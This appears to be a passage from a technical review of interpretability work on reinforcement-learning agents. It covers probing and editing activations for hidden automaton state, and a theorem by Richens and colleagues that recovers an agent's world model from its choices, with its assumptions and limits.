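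Adding an action that leaves the state unchanged also raised the reward from 0.50 to 0.89 and the probe gap from 0.17 to 0.27, but each condition had only three training runs. In another set of five runs, the unmodified task gave a reward of 0.72 and a probe gap of 0.24, so the true benefit may be smaller.

### Whether the agents used the hidden state

A readable state did not guarantee good play. In a task that required the sequence to end in 1000, the probe gap was 0.62 but the reward was only 0.41. Allchin calls this a planning gap and distinguishes it from a perception gap, in which the probe can't find the state.

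To test whether the agents used the state, Allchin edited the activations along the probe's direction and checked whether the agent's preferred action changed as the automaton's rule predicted. In seven policies that had also learned to predict the true state from labels, it did so in 32 to 68% of cases, compared with 0 to 21% for edits of the same size in random directions. In five policies that had learned from reward alone to end a sequence in 101, the edits worked in 4 to 47% of cases, compared with 4 to 7% for random directions, and two of the five did no better than random. Besides making the state readable, training with labels may therefore make the policy more likely to rely on it.

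The automaton's state belongs to the environment, but the agent's past actions help determine it. Allchin's probes do not test whether a network tracks those actions separately. In parity, the agent could count its own 1s and the environment's 1s separately, but the reward depends only on whether the total is even. If both choose symbols at random and each has contributed at least one, the parity of the total gives no information about the parity of the agent's own count. A probe for the parity of the agent's count would therefore be 50% accurate on a network that stored only the parity of the total.

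A small change to the task would reward the agent for tracking the two counts separately. At the end of each episode, a signal could indicate either the agent's own count or the environment's, and the agent would earn reward for correctly reporting whether that count was even. Because the agent could not predict which count the signal would indicate, it would need to remember both. If probes found both counts in this agent but not in one trained on the original task, we could attribute the difference to the reward.

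### Recovering a world model from behaviour

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, one can recover an approximate model of its environment from its choices, without looking at its activations. The model consists of transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), each the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

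The theorem has several assumptions. The environment has finitely many states, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. It also accepts goals with up to n steps to complete in order, including goals that offer alternative ways to succeed. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Under these assumptions, a researcher can estimate each transition probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

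√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for 51-step goals and about 0.01 for 5,001-step goals. An agent that often fails can still reveal an accurate model if it handles long enough goals.

The proof recovers the model by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose that a door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it. A researcher gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

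- Press the red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times.
- Press the blue button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

When k is 6, the red option succeeds 35% of the time and the blue option 65%, so a capable robot presses the blue button. When k is 7, the red option succeeds 62% of the time, so the robot presses the red button. From this switch, the researcher can infer that the door opens roughly 70% of the time. The researcher only needs to see which button the robot presses first, and can repeat the procedure for every state and action.

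Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell as the agent became capable of longer goals, even though the agent violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. They also proved that an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

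*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of the state, if δ is below one half. It also shows that goals with just two alternatives are enough for agents that do not choose at random. However, the extension to partial observation defines goals by the true state, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent could succeed without a model of the underlying state.

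Few probed agents meet the theorem's conditions. A Sokoban agent can't undo every push, so it can't reach every state from every other. The blind navigation agent accepts different destinations, but not long sequences of goals with alternatives. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a world model in either agent.

### What a recovered model leaves open

The state in this theorem covers everything relevant to what happens next, including the agent's own body and position, so the recovered model describes the agent and its surroundings together. Richens and colleagues point out that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for something like planning. Unlike the kernels that extend a path in the Sokoban network, the recovered probabilities have no identified location in the weights or activations.

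Two networks with identical behaviour can store the same state in different ways. Suppose the agent in the eleven-cell corridor shares it with a cart that moves at random, and the two can pass each other. One network stores the agent's cell in one unit and the cart's cell in another. A second has 121 units, one for each combination of cells, and only the unit for the current combination is active. Both networks can compute the same policy, so the recovery procedure gives the same model for both.

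A linear probe doesn't distinguish the two networks either. In the second network, the probe can give each unit a weight equal to the agent's cell in that unit's combination, which predicts the agent's position without error. The difference appears only when a researcher edits the activations. In the first network, adding 1 to the agent's unit moves the agent's represented position one cell to the right, wherever the cart is. In the second, moving the agent from cell 3 to cell 4 means turning off one unit and turning on another, and which units depends on the cart's position, so an edit that works when the cart is at cell 7 produces a meaningless pattern when the cart is at cell 2.

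The recovered model could still help a researcher decide what to look for. In it, the agent's actions would change the probabilities for its own next cell but not for the cart's. The researcher could therefore use behaviour to draw the boundary between agent and environment, without deciding in advance which variables belong to the agent. The same method could help with a robot whose motor strength varies, if the researcher included motor strength in the state. Testing whether the network represents the same boundary requires editing its activations.
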